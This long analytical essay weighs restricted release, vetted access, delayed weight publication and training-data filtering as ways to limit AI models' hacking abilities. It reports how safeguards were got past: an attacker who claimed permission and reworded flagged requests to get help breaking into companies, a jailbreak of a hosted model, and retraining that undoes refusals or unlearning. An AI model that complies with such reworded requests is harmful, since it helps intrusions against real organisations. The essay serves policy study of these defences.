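Anthropic's own results also suggest that a public model could have done much of the work. In the three weeks after the company released a security tool for business customers in the spring, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

Mythos Preview was more unusual for its ability to build exploits. Epoch AI estimated that its abilities, measured mostly on exploit tests, were about seven months ahead of the trend. If Anthropic had sold unrestricted access in April, attackers would have gained this ability, while defenders would have become somewhat better at what they could already do. The restriction may therefore have helped more by keeping the model from attackers for 20 weeks than by giving it to 200 organisations.

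Sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on some tests, and OpenAI released it to the public without any catastrophe. But Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and concluded that the version Glasswing partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. GPT-5.5 also came with safeguards. Its release therefore suggests that Anthropic could have safely released a model as strong as GPT-5.5 with safeguards, but provides little evidence about whether releasing Mythos Preview without them would have been safe.

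Anthropic moved to a guarded release in June. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it sold Claude Fable 5 to the public and reserved a nearly identical model, Mythos 5, for vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as Fable with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. So the public got the new model's general abilities immediately, and the restriction applied mainly to hacking.

### Vetted access as a permanent arrangement

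OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI made one of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and that it then beat Mythos 5 on key tests. In the same week, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits began Patch the Planet, a project to improve open-source software.

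It is unclear how many flaws OpenAI's programmes have fixed, or how much worse off defenders would have been without them. But the programmes gave companies outside Glasswing another way to get a strong model. This matters when judging Anthropic's restriction, because a company that Anthropic turned away could apply to OpenAI, while an attacker would have had to deceive one of the two developers to get access.

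Anthropic widened its own scheme on 6 October. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, according to The Hacker News. "Defense" covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. "Red Team" adds authorised attacks on a network. "Specialized" has the fewest safeguards, and Anthropic reserves it for a few organisations that test safety systems. Anthropic compared how the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 handled 50 simulated attack tasks.

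| Customer | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| No vetted access | 50 of 50 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | None |

With Red Team access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. An ordinary customer got no help, so the safeguards seem to have worked as intended. But they depend heavily on vetting, because a criminal who took over a Red Team account would have the model's full ability until Anthropic noticed.

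The expansion came more than five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Teams that joined in October may have gained access to a better model than GLM-5.3, but they had no head start in defending against the abilities attackers already had from GLM-5.3.

### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised to release the weights in two weeks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

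The delay applied mainly to the weights, since the public could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service. KrASIA reports that the company limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. Axios describes the testers only as selected security partners working in controlled environments, so outsiders can't judge how qualified or independent they were.

Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to downloaded copies. Z.ai's description of the model on Hugging Face lists many test scores but no results from the safety review.

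Z.ai published the weights either on time or three days early, depending on the source. noze found that they came out on 25 August, while Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, gives the date as 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement. The licence requires a security review by Z.ai before companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue can sell access to the model. That threshold excludes almost every likely attacker, and a criminal would ignore the rule anyway.

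Cornelißen concludes that nobody outside Z.ai can judge what the delay achieved, though the timing suggests that it did little for patching. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so a maintainer who learned of one on the first day of the delay would have finished the fix at about the time the weights came out, and users would still have had to install it. On the first day of the delay, Z.ai reported that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, so those discoveries did not depend on the delay.

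Without the delay, attackers would have had the weights two weeks sooner. There is no public evidence that earlier access would have changed much. In the best-known attack involving GLM-5.3, South Korean banks began disclosing breaches a month after the release, and the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek.

A short delay can also help a developer find out whether a model is too dangerous to publish, and two weeks may be long enough for that. But before the tests were complete, Z.ai had told the public when to expect the weights, so stopping the release would have broken a promise to its users.

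### The US order of June 2026

Governments can also limit access to a model, as the US did on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the US and those on Anthropic's staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

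The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration in which someone had used the jailbreak to find a few minor, known flaws, and noted that other public models could find them without one. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

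Officials first let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

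If Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is right, the order prevented very little harm, because the same help was available elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in describing the jailbreak that way, and the government did not publish its evidence. The order's drawbacks are clearer. Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and foreign defenders who had Mythos 5 lost it, while some American defenders got it back early.

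On 16 June, four days into the suspension, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The US could withdraw an American company's hosted model within hours, but it had no similar way to recall a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

### Whether restriction is moot

Tom Uren argued on 26 June that such orders target the wrong problem. Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and said governments should focus on making computer systems harder to attack. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this to mean that the agencies, too, had given up on keeping the technology from criminals.

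Uren supports the argument with a case from the research group OALABS. A man in Ethiopia with little apparent skill broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got help each time by rewording the request. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer.

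The case is good evidence that restricting frontier models does not stop ordinary hacking. But Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was good at finding flaws and building exploits, and Uren accepts that the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was weaker at both. He also writes that open-weight models could not yet run a fully automated campaign on request. He called the debate moot two months before GLM-5.3 came out.

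Someone can also agree that attackers will eventually get every ability and still want to delay them. A lag of 4 to 7 months gives defenders time to fix many flaws, and those flaws stay fixed after attackers catch up. In the invented example, defenders fix another 150 flaws with each extra month. Anthropic similarly described Glasswing's aim as giving the most important defenders an advantage before comparable models became common.

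Uren's position is stronger if defenders fix few flaws during the delay. If those in the example fixed only 10 a month, they would fix 50 of the 1,000 in five months, and the restriction would mostly postpone the same attacks. The open-source ledger looks more like this case, while Mozilla's results look more like the original example. Postponing attacks has some value, since it spares victims for those months, but it would hardly justify keeping a useful model from thousands of defenders.

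Defenders also need a new delay each time a stronger model arrives, because it may find another 1,000 flaws that the previous one missed. One developer can end that delay for everyone by publishing early. Uren's preferred remedy does not depend on every developer cooperating, but it is slow, and a few months of restriction can give governments and companies time to begin it.

### Defenders left out

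Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in 500 of the estimated total. The ratio overstates the problem, because when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, all its customers can install the repair, including small hospitals without access to Mythos Preview.

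It does need somebody to check the rest of its software. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 flaws in the example are in programs whose makers have no access to the model. The defenders with access would fix the other 600 in four months and have none left to fix in a fifth. Giving the other makers access would then help more than extending the delay.

The programme also creates problems for those it excludes. Attackers can study every fix that a member publishes, which endangers a hospital that is slow to install updates, whether or not it was offered early access. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have to deal with the large number of reports.

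Ordinary safeguards can hinder people who have not been vetted. Cornelißen describes a commercial model that refused an open-source maintainer's request to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. In August, Z.ai offered one alternative, a programme in which its models scan public open-source code on request. Anthropic launched a similar service for maintainers in October, by which time anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to scan the same code.

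## Reducing dangerous abilities before weights are published

Once the weights are published, any lasting protection has to be in the model itself. Before publication, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, leave harmful material out of its training data, or try to make the model harder to retrain.

### Why refusals are weak protection

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The developer shapes how the model behaves in post-training, including which requests it refuses. Refusal training mostly changes whether the model will use its knowledge. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a fairly small amount of further training can make it available again.

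Some researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models after pretraining, but this approach, called unlearning, has not held up much better. Casper and colleagues report that developers of these methods often describe models that withstand retraining by an attacker on thousands of examples. When other researchers test the methods, even the best fail after several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The few methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

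### Leaving material out of training

Nobody can recover knowledge from a model that never learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a keyword search to remove every document that contained at least two suspect terms, about 8% of the collection. For the last phase of training, some versions used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

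Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The protection also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as protection added only after pretraining.

However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. The models were small, and the main test was a multiple-choice exam, which measures knowledge rather than laboratory skill. The models could still use dangerous information if it was supplied with the question, as a search tool might do. Adding a post-training defence helped, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied information together.

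Filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other knowledge. Their largest filtered models were about as good with medical text as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 as much compute, and the effect grew with model size. But the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, and the compute comparison measures how little medicine the models had learned. It doesn't show how hard it would be to teach them medicine afterwards.

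Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. But Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers tried it with gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better on whole fields of science than on narrow topics or attitudes such as toxicity.

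### The price of retraining

A developer can also train a model to be bad at one subject while it learns everything else. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data for a one-billion-parameter model and regularly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. Restoring the missing medical knowledge then required more than 20 times as much text as with filtering alone.

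Multiples like this matter only if the starting cost is high enough. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Larger models cost more to retrain. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's Hugging Face download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. That is about 400 times as many as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models has. If retraining one of their models costs $50, the same retraining might cost $20,000 for Kimi, and 20 times as much retraining would cost $400,000. The true figures would probably be lower, because Kimi uses only some of its parameters for each token.

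A ransomware gang could afford to spend $20,000 on retraining a model and might hesitate at $400,000, but a state agency could easily afford either. Only one group has to pay, since it can share the retrained model with everybody else. These multiples come from experiments in medicine and biology, none of which measured how hard it is to restore hacking skills.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI tried data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. During post-training, the company saw the model steadily improve at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both from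 the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot announced the model on 23 October, offered it immediately through its own service and promised to release the weights by 4 November. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It may also have had legal reasons, since a week before the announcement China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to discover flaws.

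To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without them. Its unpublished test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to run arbitrary code. Constantin also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

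| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

The last column is inferred, but all four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks exactly. If that is the true number, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts, which could easily be chance. A test of 42 tasks would fit as well, and a difference of four tasks could also be chance. Even if the effect is real, the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement from Kimi K3.

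Moonshot also said that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If the company used this as a rule for releases, it could publish ever more dangerous models as long as closed ones stayed ahead. The comparison also leaves out attackers who avoid closed models to keep their work secret. For them, the better comparison is with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which did slightly better than the released Kimi on Moonshot's test. Judging by that result alone, Kimi would add little to their ability to build exploits.

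But building exploits is only one part of hacking. On AISI's simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5. It probably gives attackers some added help in moving through a network, whatever effect the reductions before release had on its ability to build exploits. AISI tested only the released model, so its results can't show how much better the model would have done without those reductions.

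### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

Programmers who fix software flaws and attackers who exploit them both need to understand what happens when a program receives input its author did not expect. A keyword search can find most documents about a dangerous biological virus, but lessons about software flaws are spread through bug reports, code changes and ordinary manuals. Removing all of these lessons from the training data would probably make the model a worse programmer, and many people use these models mainly for programming.

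Hacking also draws on skills that aren't specific to security. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly and stopped too early. Training that fixes those faults makes a model better at long tasks in general, including attacks. Casper and colleagues list the separation of offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question for data filtering.

Kimi went from 33% to 81% on the exploit test after Moonshot had cut the security material. This seems to support the pessimists, but it is not a fair test of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pretraining, whereas Moonshot began with Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever its pretraining text contained about security. The general training may have taught the model to use that knowledge better. Filtering from the start might have a much larger effect, but Moonshot would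 have to build a new base model to test this.

There is also evidence that a model's ability to build exploits can vary separately from its general ability. Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits than in general ability. GLM-5.3 shares a base model with its predecessor, but became far better at building exploits after Z.ai trained it to find flaws. A developer can therefore avoid some of the danger by not adding such training.

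Attackers can add the removed knowledge back themselves. Published software fixes and hacking practice challenges are free online, and an agent can look up technical documentation as it works. Casper and colleagues say nobody has properly tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject searches for information as well as one that has that knowledge. If it does, removing knowledge will limit a hacking agent less than exam scores suggest.

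### What defenders lose

Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Its data removal works against that aim. Defenders can find flaws without building exploits, but a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious, which helps maintainers who already receive more reports than they can check.

Removing hacking skills from a model may also hurt defenders more than attackers. A criminal group that wants the missing skills can retrain the model or get a copy from someone who has. A small hospital is unlikely to do either, and its security supplier may be reluctant to use a modified model from an unknown source.

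Moonshot could reduce this drawback by offering vetted security teams the full version, which it has already trained, through its own service, much as Anthropic does with Mythos.

Filters can also remove useful material. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so their filter took out many harmless documents too. Their models did not get worse at unrelated subjects, but an equally broad security filter could remove much of what defenders need to know about writing safe code.

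### Data removal and delay together

The hypothetical company from the discussion of head starts allows a rough comparison. Its software contained 10 of the 1,000 flaws that a new model could find, and attackers built exploits for a tenth of those still unfixed. Suppose data removal prevents 10% of the exploits, roughly the reduction on Moonshot's test, and the company installs every fix immediately.

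| Head start | Chance that an exploit works, without data removal | With data removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 61% |
| Two weeks | 62% | 58% |
| Five months | 22% | 20% |

In this example, removing the data helps about as much as a two-week delay. Removal would have to prevent three-quarters of the exploits to match a five-month head start in which defenders worked quickly. No published result on hacking skills shows a reduction close to that size.

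The benefits of a delay also last longer than those of filtering the training data, because a flaw that a company has fixed stays fixed whichever model attackers use. Filtering limits only one model, and its value disappears if someone retrains that model or a rival publishes an unfiltered one. But it protects organisations that are slow to install fixes, and it works from the day of release without any effort from them. For deepfakes, where defenders have little to patch, filtering is more useful than a delay.

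For hacking, data removal can supplement delaying release but can't yet replace it. It also makes some delay more necessary, because the developer has to check whether the removal worked. Casper and colleagues warn that a filter's failure may show only at the end of a long training run, when the only full remedy is to start again.

A delay also gives developers time to test a maliciously retrained version of the model. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release. They suggest that developers could also use the delay to let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers and monitor what customers try to make it do. To learn much from this, developers would have to leave harmful requests largely unblocked, but they could still shut the service down.
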